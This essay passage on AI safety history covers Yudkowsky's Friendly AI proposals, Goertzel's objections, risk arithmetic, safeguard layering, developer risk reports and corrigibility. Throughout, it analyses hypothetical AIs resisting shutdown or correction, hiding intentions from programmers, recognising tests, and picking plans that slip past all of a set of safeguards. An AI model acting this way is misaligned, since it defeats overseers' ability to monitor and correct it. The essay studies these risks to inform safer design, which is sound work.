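Yudkowsky had a second reason for planning around the more powerful AI. The lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians depend on a traffic-control AI, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of the nanotechnology scenario should count as much as the certainty of the traffic-control one.

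If the world has six billion people, roughly its population in 2001, a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 0.001 × 6 billion, or six million lives. If the city's traffic involves six million people, certain death for all of them is the same loss. Raising the chance that everyone in the world dies to 1 per cent makes the expected loss 60 million, ten times the loss in the traffic.

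Yudkowsky said that he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, meaning someone who decides only by adding up expected benefits and harms. He argued only that designers should consider how much is at stake in a scenario as well as how probable it is. That seems hard to dispute, since people insure their houses against fire without expecting one.

But the calculation leaves out how many lives preparing would save. If a safeguard against the larger disaster cuts its chance from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, it saves three million expected lives. If it only cuts the chance to 0.099 per cent, it saves 60,000, and a measure that prevents a tenth of the traffic deaths that are certain to happen saves ten times as many. So high stakes justify attention to a scenario, but they don't show that any particular precaution is worth taking.

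The calculation also sets no probability below which the risk can be ignored. At one chance in a billion, the expected loss is still six lives, and counting future generations can make it far larger. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the result would depend almost entirely on a guess. The argument is much more convincing at 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, where someone could at least give reasons for choosing one figure over the other.

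### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

By 2010 some people treated the danger as nearly certain. Ben Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and later held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his open-source AI project OpenCog in 2008. When he blogged about his work, commenters told him that creating such an AI without a proof of its Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. Some said they hoped his project would fail.

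He answered them on 29 October. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he reconstructed one from what he had read and heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
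2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the second because human values have changed many times and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not confidently estimate the odds, and he considered it very unlikely before some AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He had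 no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was. His main complaint was that his critics talked as if they had shown a frightening outcome was likely, when they had shown only that it was possible.

He was right about the logic. "Highly likely" is a claim about probability, and we have to multiply the chances of the separate steps, as with the four conditions of an exploit. If a hard takeoff has a 90 per cent chance, and a takeoff without a provably Friendly design has a 90 per cent chance of ending badly, the chance of disaster by this route is 81 per cent. If both figures are 50 per cent, it is 25 per cent, and if both are 10 per cent, it is 1 per cent. Anyone who says "highly likely" should give some reason for choosing the first pair of figures.

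But even the last pair gives an expected loss of 60 million lives in a world of six billion, which is ample reason to design with care. So Goertzel's objection counts much more against the Scary Idea than against the conservative assumptions. He seems to have accepted something like this. He agreed that AI might in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he called the Scary Idea worth keeping in mind, alongside risks he considered more definite, such as malicious people using early AIs for mass destruction.

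Goertzel also named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. Readers on LessWrong wanted a source for the claim about Bostrom, who had clearly urged caution. One reader pointed out that a person can urge caution without believing that projects like Goertzel's will probably end the human race.

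Others responded to Goertzel's argument itself. One reader thought he had misstated the second premise. In this reader's view, the bigger problem is that programmers will underestimate how hard it is to give an AI complex values and settle for a crude version, not that the AI will later drift away from them. This version of the premise looks better than Goertzel's, and his point about the robustness of human values does not answer it, because those values could survive any amount of change in humans and still be very hard to write into a machine.

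Another reader asked how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and still carry on with his project. Either he was nearly certain that his own design would turn out well, or he accepted a significant risk and did not see why it alarmed anyone. A third possibility is that he thought the risk of waiting was greater.

### What waiting costs

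Goertzel thought that holding back would be a serious mistake. He wrote that many people die every day, and that advanced AI could help cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. A commenter had likened him to the perpetrators of the Holocaust, and he responded in kind by suggesting that people who avoid building beneficial AI are killing his grandmother.

The joke contains a real objection to the stakes calculation, which counted the harm from building an AI but not the harm from failing to build one. Suppose that 55 million people die each year and that a beneficial AI would save them all. A year's delay would then mean 55 million more deaths, about 0.9 per cent of a world population of six billion. By this arithmetic, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

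Both sides could object to that figure. No AI would prevent every death from its first day, so the true toll of a delay is probably much lower. The figure also leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them makes extinction far worse than a delay. But other technologies might destroy humanity during a delay. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote that he and Goertzel agreed that humans are on a risky course in general.

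Whether to build an AI at all depends on actual probabilities, which a conservative assumption can't provide. The assumption is more useful for choosing between designs once someone has decided to build. It is then usually sensible to pick the design that would survive worse conditions, provided that it doesn't take much more work or money.

The risk is still hard to estimate. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. He has said that 10 per cent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next twenty years, and in April 2024 he put the existential risk at more than 50 per cent. The second figure has no time limit, so the two don't necessarily conflict, but they would suggest very different policies.

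Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why better figures are scarce. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (how far a model's aims match its developers' intentions), but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Goertzel's demand for an argument about likelihood was fair in 2010 and still is, and it applies equally to anyone who says the risk is low.

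### Can a designer be too careful?

Yudkowsky conceded that engineers can always make assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible", and he gave two examples. If the system that begins the takeoff is stupid enough, he wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training would have a lasting effect on it. If developers breed populations of AIs that compete and evolve, he thought Friendliness would become substantially more difficult.

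Both examples match entries in his own tables. In the first table, he asks designers to assume that a takeoff can begin in a system without general intelligence, and in the second, to assume many diverse AIs, possibly evolving. A designer who adopted every conservative assumption at once might therefore have no design left. The bridge comparison hides this problem because traffic is only heavier or lighter, and an engineer can always add steel. AI can be harder in many different ways, and one design may not be able to handle them all.

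Yudkowsky answered the worry about a stupid starting system by pointing to controlled ascent, which means slowing the AI's self-improvement. This changes the conditions that the design must survive, just as an engineer who can't build a bridge for fifteen-ton trucks can put up a weight limit. Controlled ascent is also a constraint that might fail, though failure is less likely while the AI is still young and weak.

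He judged the remaining assumptions mostly by how much work they would add. He expected the first AIs to run on ordinary multiprocessor machines, yet he thought it fair to require a method that would also work on irregular hardware where radiation flips bits at random. He argued that if a few flipped bits could break an AI's Friendliness, it would probably not survive the AI's redesign of its own mind either. He also thought this robustness might take designers little work, since a self-modifying AI could write much of the code. He wanted designers to "oversolve" the problem and look back on an easy win, because there is always one surprise that nobody planned for.

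Goertzel used a different example to argue that this reasoning proves too much. He suggested that aliens might be watching the Earth, waiting to swoop down and eat everyone once humans reach an IQ of 333. No formal proof can exclude this, and nobody can estimate its odds. He asked whether it was really more outlandish than the Scary Idea.

I think a designer can answer him. Nothing suggests that the aliens would punish reaching 333 rather than failing to reach it, so the possibility gives no reason to act one way rather than another. But designers do have reason to expect flaws in constraints, because every programmer has seen software do something its author did not intend, and a more capable search tends to find more of the available routes. Designers can also respond to such flaws by closing routes or changing what the AI is searching for.

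Goertzel's doubts about proof are harder to answer. A proof about a mathematical program covers a physical computer only if our theories of physics are right, and physicists have revised those theories before. "Safety" is also too vague, as it stands, to state in a theorem. Goertzel also strongly suspected that any generally intelligent system with realistic computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. GOLEM, the only one of his own designs that he thought might be provably safe, needed far too much computation to build.

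The conservative assumptions do not require a proof of safety. An engineer can sign for a bridge that has a margin above its load rating without proving that it will stand under every conceivable load. If only a proof were enough, perhaps no practical design would qualify, and the standard couldn't help anyone choose between a careful design and a reckless one.

### Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten

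A natural response to unreliable safeguards is to use several. Suppose an AI's developers train it to be averse to some kind of harm, monitor what it does, and cut it off from outside networks. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

The result changes if a single cause can defeat all three safeguards. Let *c* be the chance of that cause, and suppose each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall. When the shared cause is absent, each must fail with probability *q* = (0.1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The chance that all three fail is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

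| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

A 1 per cent chance of a shared cause that makes all three safeguards fail makes total failure more than ten times as likely. At 10 per cent, the second and third safeguards add no protection. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each fails one time in ten in every row.

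The three safeguards can easily share a cause of failure. The same people may design all three and make the same philosophical mistake in each. The safeguards may also share components. Developers today typically use one advanced AI to watch another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the two have similar training, the monitor may overlook the other's mistakes.

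An AI that searches for a way through can defeat all three safeguards even when they share no cause of failure. Suppose 10,000 plans would achieve the AI's goal but cause harm. Each safeguard misses 1,000 of them, and if the misses are independent, about ten plans get past all three. An accident would hit one of those ten about once in a thousand times. An AI that can work out which plans will succeed picks one of the ten every time, so all three safeguards fail together even though each still misses only 1,000 plans.

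The AI in this example need not be hostile, so the example doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky criticised as the adversarial attitude, the habit of treating an AI as an enemy to be coerced. But an AI that is averse to the harm itself has no reason to search for those ten plans, so it can be misleading to give the safeguard in its goals the same 10 per cent failure rate as the other two.

An AI that cannot tell which plans will work has to try them. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give it about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if people notice the first blocked attempt and shut the AI down, its chance stays at 0.1 per cent. Layers therefore protect much better when failed attempts raise an alarm, and when the AI can't rehearse its plans in private.

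People do not always notice when a safeguard is down. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the AI company Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. During those months, anyone calculating the odds for three layers of safeguards would have counted this one as working. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not an AI acting on its own, but a monitor can fail unnoticed in the same way.

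### Who has to show what

Goertzel's critics wanted to put the burden of proof on AI developers, much as an engineer must show that a bridge will stand before opening it. Goertzel wanted anyone predicting disaster to argue for it. Both demands are reasonable because they concern different claims. If neither side meets its burden, nobody knows whether the AI would be safe, and that is a poor basis for going ahead.

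Some developers now publish arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from a chain of claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The report then argues that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that various safeguards would probably stop lesser kinds from causing a catastrophe. The company rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

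METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

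Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Even so, they agree for the very reason Yudkowsky told designers never to depend on. A bridge that stands because no trucks have come yet is safe today, and that kind of evidence is good for a decision about today's models. But it is weak evidence about the next model. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over a period of months.

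Anthropic's list of limitations resembles the conservative assumptions. The company allows that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, had already warned that this last problem may weaken alignment tests. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test even if it would behave badly elsewhere, as in the example where a pass barely changed the odds.

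Reviews of a separate risk, that AI will automate research and development, also show that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is insufficient. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR had much greater access to the company's data by November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

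As models become more capable, developers will no longer be able to argue that they are safe because of their limits, and will have to rely more on what they can observe of a model and what they know of its goals. Observation is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor a model, including how much of its reasoning they can see, are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

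## Building an AI that does not want to break its constraints

If barriers can fail and people can't see everything an AI is thinking, safety depends heavily on what the AI wants. Yudkowsky focused mostly on this in *Creating Friendly AI*. He complained that people imagine "layering safeguards on safeguards" to handle situations that would arise only long after an AI had started to go wrong. He thought that would be too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

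Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that can rewrite itself, in which a safeguard lasts only as long as the AI sees a reason to keep it. Douglas Lenat met a small version of this problem in his program Eurisko. One of its rules earned almost the highest possible score by naming itself as a discoverer whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, until he blocked their access to a small part of it. Yudkowsky expected this remedy to work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term.

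"Already lost" seems too strong for those early stages. If an AI stops wanting to be Friendly while it is still less capable than its programmers, they may well notice and repair it. The claim is much more plausible for an AI that can outwit them.

### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky traced the adversarial attitude, the habit of treating an AI as an enemy, partly to old stories about wishes. In some, a djinn or devil resents its orders and picks whatever reading suits it, so a man who asks for youth becomes a baby. In others, the servant doesn't understand the order, like the golem that goes on digging a ditch for ten miles. People who imagine a resentful servant word their wishes ever more carefully, adding a subclause for each trick they can think of.

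People who decide to cross the street don't worry that they will misread their own decision as an instruction to pave it over. Yudkowsky concluded that minds in general don't misread wishes they generate themselves. He therefore wanted programmers to build into the AI whatever in themselves produced the wish, so that the AI would arrive at the same wish on its own. He called this unity of will. The AI was supposed to agree with an idealised, altruistic human rather than copy its programmers' purposes, faults included.

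The street example is convincing for a mind that already has the right intentions, but it does little to show how to give an AI those intentions, which is the harder task.

Yudkowsky also argued that the adversarial attitude keeps creating more work for programmers. If they impose a rule that the AI has no reason of its own to keep, they have to worry every time it gets better at examining itself. They add a second rule to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and eventually they want the AI to stay stupid. If the AI shares the rule's purpose, getting better at examining itself makes it better at keeping the rule.

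### One supergoal

In the design he proposed, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, and the AI values every other goal only because it expects that goal to lead to Friendliness. The AI improves itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good, and it answers users' requests because doing so usually helps them.

Programmers may be tempted to add supergoals besides Friendliness. For example, they might worry that the AI will spend all its time helping the people in front of it when it could help far more people later by improving itself first. They could then give self-improvement a separate value, higher than that of Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this an incorrect "hack". The programmers want self-improvement only because of the people it will eventually help, and the AI should want it for the same reason.

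He explained Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example in the same way. People want a proof for various reasons, but not badly enough to die for it. If the proof becomes the AI's supergoal, the AI never learns about those reasons.

If Friendliness is an AI's only supergoal, a harmful plan never acquires any value, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule it. But this holds only if the AI foresees the harm, and it can't think through every consequence of every small action. Yudkowsky suggested using checks that take little computation to decide when the AI should look further ahead. For example, it could estimate how many grams of matter a plan would affect. The estimate for dismantling the solar system should be large enough to make the AI examine that plan carefully before acting.

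A disadvantage of a single supergoal is that a mistake in it spreads to everything the AI values, so the design needs a way to find and correct such mistakes.

### What the programmers say is evidence

A young AI learns what Friendliness is mainly from its programmers. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat their statements as evidence, like a thermometer reading. In one example, the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. If the action is unFriendly, it expects the programmers to say so 90 per cent of the time. If the action is Friendly, it expects them to call it unFriendly by mistake once in 10,000 times.

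Out of 100,000 possible worlds, then, the programmers correctly call the action unFriendly in 9,000 and wrongly call it unFriendly in nine. When the AI hears them call it unFriendly, the chance that they are right rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9 per cent, so one sentence from them is enough to reverse the AI's fairly confident belief that the action is Friendly.

The result depends heavily on how often the AI thinks its programmers are wrong. Keeping Yudkowsky's other figures and changing only that one gives the following:

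| How often the AI expects them to condemn a Friendly action | Chance that the action is unFriendly, once they condemn it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16.7% |

So the programmers can correct the AI only as long as it considers them reliable, and it will judge that for itself. If they label statements as 99 per cent certain and one in five turns out to be false, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as meaning 80 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that programmers never exaggerate to an AI, even to make a warning sound more urgent.

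A deliberate lie could do much more damage, because much of the AI's reason for trusting its programmers is that they told it they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky admitted that this trust is partly circular. If the AI catches them lying about something basic, and then lying again to cover it up, it has to doubt nearly everything they taught it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that no amount of reassurance can remove a doubt the AI has reached independently. If it reads about human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overstate everything, it can't be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything on their word alone.

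### Goals that might be wrong

Evidence can change an AI's goals only if the AI thinks its goals could be mistaken. Under what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, the AI treats its stored description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside its memory. He compared this to knowing that the sky is blue, since an AI could change its concept of the sky to green without changing the sky itself.

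He distinguished three things an AI might aim at. If it aims to satisfy whatever its memory contains under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. If it aims at the particular description it has now, it won't cheat that way, but it will also resist programmers who want to improve the description. Only an AI that aims at what the description is meant to capture has a reason both to leave the description alone and to let people correct it.

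For example, programmers might give an AI three goals: to relieve pain, to prevent deaths and to stop anyone from cutting into a person's body. They add the third with stabbings in mind, but it would also require the AI to stop a surgeon from removing an inflamed appendix.

If the AI treats its goals as final, it can see that they conflict here and weigh them against each other, but it can't conclude that the third goal is a mistake, since there is nothing for the goal to be mistaken about. When the programmers try to delete that goal, the AI refuses for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. Its later self would pursue only two of its three present goals.

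Suppose the AI treats its goals as an estimate of what the programmers meant, and starts out 90 per cent sure of the third goal. It knows that surgery saves lives and that the programmers approve of hospitals, which would be strange for people who objected to all cutting. Suppose this lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. Using Yudkowsky's figures for a similar choice, it has a 50 per cent chance of doing the right thing if it acts at once and a 90 per cent chance if it asks first. So it asks, and when the programmers explain that they meant stabbings, it rewrites the goal.

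The second AI welcomes corrections because it wants to do what the programmers meant and knows that it may have misunderstood, so it doesn't need a separate goal of obeying corrections. In his 2002 exchange with Zero Powers, Yudkowsky wrote that people can imagine a programmer saying "Oops", and that a Friendly AI has to be able to understand that too.

An AI can still act under this kind of uncertainty. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description lowers the chances of most plans by the same proportion, so it usually doesn't change which one the AI chooses. It matters when a plan would stop the AI from learning more, for example by locking the programmers out. The AI would then lose the chance to correct the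 description in the 10 per cent of cases where it is wrong, and this counts against the plan even though the AI doesn't know what the correction would be.

Yudkowsky warned that attaching a probability to each goal would not be enough. In a series of imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI won't accept a correction. The second aims to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. The fourth remembers that it has misunderstood such things before and that a short delay does little harm, so it checks with the programmer first.

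### Rules for an AI that can't yet see the reasons

Until an AI is wise enough to behave like the fourth AI, it needs simpler rules, which Yudkowsky called injunctions. An injunction is a planning rule that the AI applies even when its view of the situation suggests otherwise. People follow one when they leave early for the airport without expecting any particular delay. Programmers might use an injunction to mark an action as dangerous before the AI can predict the danger itself.

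He thought most people who proposed such rules misunderstood what the rules could do. A person on a diet may find it easier to refuse all biscuits than to consider each one, because an absolute rule helps against temptation. The kind of AI he imagined would feel no temptation, so making its rules unconditional, or adding further rules to protect them, would not make them stronger. It would only make them take less account of the circumstances.

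He made an exception for what he called ethical injunctions, which the AI should never break because it is more likely to be wrong than right when it decides to break them. His main example was a rule against hiding its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Hiding them could be right in some cases, such as when the programmers were about to ruin the AI by mistake. But out of 100 possible futures in which the AI concludes that it should hide something, its goals might have gone wrong in 95 and the programmers might be at fault in only five. The AI should then want something to stop it in all 100. An exception for cases where the AI felt justified would make the rule useless, because the AI would feel justified every time.

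This makes it hard to say when the rule should end. A sufficiently wise AI ought to be able to drop it, but a faulty AI might also think itself sufficiently wise. Yudkowsky suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than any human, with a wide margin for error. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not overrate itself just because a rule was inconvenient. That assumption is doubtful for today's models, which learn from human writing and might pick up this human habit.

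Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI that has stopped being Friendly may ignore its injunctions, and that one Friendly enough to follow them may not need them. He thought injunctions were mainly useful for letting a Friendly AI and its programmers guard together against the possibility that a later version would go wrong.

### Safeguards that the AI would rebuild

Yudkowsky rejected the adversarial attitude but still supported safeguards. He argued that if failure is a real possibility, a Friendly AI should agree that precautions are necessary. If programmers asked it about another new and untested AI, it would presumably recommend safeguards. It has no special attachment to itself, so it should recommend the same ones when it looks at its own code.

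A hypothetical example shows why the AI might accept a safeguard that gets in its way. Suppose it expects to do 100 units of good, and keeping a readable log of its thoughts would slow it down enough to reduce that to 99. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a later version of itself will turn unFriendly and do 1,000 units of harm, and that the log would let people prevent this half the time. The log would then prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 25, units of harm. The AI should want the log as long as it thinks the chance of turning unFriendly is above 0.2 per cent.

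Yudkowsky's demanding test for such safeguards was whether the AI would rebuild them if somebody deleted them. He compared this to replacing an efficient sorting algorithm with a slower one. A self-improving AI will sooner or later notice and change it back, because it wants to sort quickly. A safeguard should be equally durable if the AI understands what it is for. For the rule against hiding, the AI would need to understand that programmers watch it, compare what they see with what they know about Friendliness, and correct the difference. It could then work out for itself that it shouldn't disable the controls they use to make changes or present its data in a form that misleads them.

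This is the design's best answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An AI that wants the programmers to know what it is doing has no use for concealment, including forms that the rule doesn't mention.

Yudkowsky also described a more elaborate safeguard, the "flight recorder". Programmers would run the AI on hardware that always behaves the same way given the same inputs, and record every input with its exact timing, so that they could later reconstruct the AI's mind as it was at any moment. If the AI decided to hide its intentions, people would have unlimited time to find that decision. To avoid detection, the AI would have to defeat both the tools in use at the time and any invented later.

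A complete check would need as much computing power as the AI had used since it first ran, and people would have to write the tools for examining its mind without any help from the AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect the Singularity Institute to be able to afford this soon. His cheaper version was a subsystem, developed with the AI's cooperation, that writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. This works only if an intention to hide something shows up in the summaries before the AI acts on it. Developers now read their models' written reasoning for much the same purpose. The UK AI Security Institute has found that less of that reasoning is visible, which makes this condition less likely to hold.

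The main strength of cooperative safeguards is that a Friendly AI can help build them before they are needed. A log it helps to build today will still be there if the AI goes wrong next year. But an AI that has been hiding its unFriendliness from the start can offer to help and leave a gap that only it knows about.

Yudkowsky expected people to see perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged the AI's Friendliness, and several dozen obvious failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. If so, a project with no serious failures so far could be fairly confident that it had no hidden ones. But he also recognized that an error could appear when the AI was already clever enough to hide it but not yet clever enough to find and fix it. Whether there is such a period depends on which ability develops first, and he gave no strong reason to expect that the ability to repair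 errors would.

### When the method of correction is wrong

Nobody built this AI, so there is no record of how its parts would behave together. Developers today couldn't follow the plan directly, because it assumes that programmers can write and inspect the AI's goals. A modern model's goals, so far as it has any, are spread through a trained network. The general idea of a system that treats its goals as possibly wrong doesn't depend on that architecture, and people still argue about it.

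The most serious objection is that the part of the AI that accepts corrections may itself contain a mistake. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a simple story. Researchers announce that they have built an AI that pursues human preferences instead of its own. The AI then says that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and that it isn't quite sure which colour that is. It would presumably be glad to learn more about the colour, but it has no doubt that people want the paperclips.

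The post explains an argument that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made against the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument applies equally to the proposal MIRI's founder made in 2001. An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose it has studied its programmers for years and is 99.9 per cent sure that some action is Friendly. It thinks they wrongly condemn a Friendly action 1 per cent of the time and catch an unFriendly one 90 per cent of the time. If they now tell it to stop, it will still be about 92 per cent sure that the action is Friendly.

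If an AI understands what people want, it may do no harm by confidently resisting shutdown, since carrying on is the right choice. But an AI that has deeply misunderstood people could be just as confident, and that is when they would most need to stop it. An AI that expects to become confident later also has a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

An AI that learns its goals may also try to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that assign probabilities to different sets of values and update those probabilities as they get new information. If such an agent can choose which of two programmers to ask about its goals, and knows that one of them always gives it goals that are easy to satisfy, it may ask that one. The AI that wanted to rewire its programmer's brain had the same incentive in a more extreme form.

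Yudkowsky wanted nothing in the AI to be exempt from correction, including the code that handles corrections. He saw a line of code only as evidence that some programmer had thought it was a good idea. If typing "you should crave ice cream" at the keyboard would not persuade the AI, writing the craving into its code shouldn't work either. An AI that thinks this way could, in principle, discover that its programmers had given it a bad method for learning about Friendliness. But it would need some standard to recognise the method as bad, and that standard also came from the programmers. Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable. He hoped that a small core of good intentions would be enough to repair everything else, but nobody has shown how small that core could be or how accurate it would need to be.

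### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky soon lost confidence in his early work. According to his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if anyone had built them. He had argued, carefully and at length, that it was wise to go ahead without complete knowledge, and he now saw that the risk he had accepted would have killed him. He decided he had to stop and say that he didn't yet know how to build such an AI.

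The essay is mainly about the 1997 designs and Yudkowsky's willingness in 2001 to press on regardless. It doesn't specifically criticize injunctions or external reference semantics. On his website, though, he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with the same name. This is good evidence that he no longer stands behind the book as a plan, but weak evidence against any particular idea in it, since he went on using some of them.

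In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He imagined a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request without giving him what he wants. The AI was to apply this distinction to humanity as a whole by working out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If a young AI found the answer too uncertain, it was to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

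By this time he had also changed his mind about the main difficulty. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal intact while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. He thought it was harder to choose something nice for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for the goal that wouldn't automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. For example, an AI whose goal depends on a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

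The story of Fred also shows how an AI could come to overrule people based on what it thinks they really want. Yudkowsky wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. He didn't think this rule was enough for a genie, which might carry out a wish that destroys the person who made it. But people can't easily correct an AI that is wrong about them if it may set aside what they say whenever it believes they would regret it.

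### Corrigibility

A decade later, MIRI took up the problem of correction separately. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist being shut down or modified. Yudkowsky and Armstrong were among the co-authors. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), described corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research.

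A MIRI research proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, notes that people may find it difficult to shut down or modify a highly advanced system without its cooperation. Yudkowsky had written something very similar in 2001, but the definition of corrigibility requires more than he did. His AI cooperates because it is still Friendly enough to see why it should be corrected, while a corrigible AI should cooperate even if its other goals have come out wrong, since that is when its creators will want to intervene.

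Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted it to shut down safely when someone pressed the button. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any new system it builds and any modified version of itself.

Meeting all these requirements at once is hard. Suppose an AI values finishing its work at 10 and being switched off at 0. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the AI has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten somebody into pressing it. If they set the value at exactly 10, the AI doesn't care either way, but then it has no reason to spend effort keeping the button working or giving one to its successors. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals, found that none had been shown to meet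 all their requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

Their result is a useful check on the 2001 design, because a button is about the simplest cooperative safeguard. Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI that understood a safeguard's purpose would want to keep it. That gives the AI a positive reason to maintain the button, which indifference does not. But the AI loses that reason if it stops sharing the purpose, and corrigibility was supposed to cover that case.

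One leading developer now combines the two approaches. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it hopes to give its Claude models. The company mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing rules, and it explains its reasons hoping the models will come to share them, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by unity of will. But it also asks them, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over their broader ethical judgement, because training may have given them mistaken values without anyone noticing. And it sets a few absolute limits that they should respect even when an argument for crossing them seems convincing. Yudkowsky justified his ethical injunctions in much the same way.

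Combining good values with deference makes sense if Anthropic can't be sure that either has worked, because each would help if the other failed. But the same training instils both, so a single fault could affect both. The constitution also describes only what Anthropic is trying to produce, and a model might learn to describe those values well without being guided by them.

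## Keeping a capable AI confined

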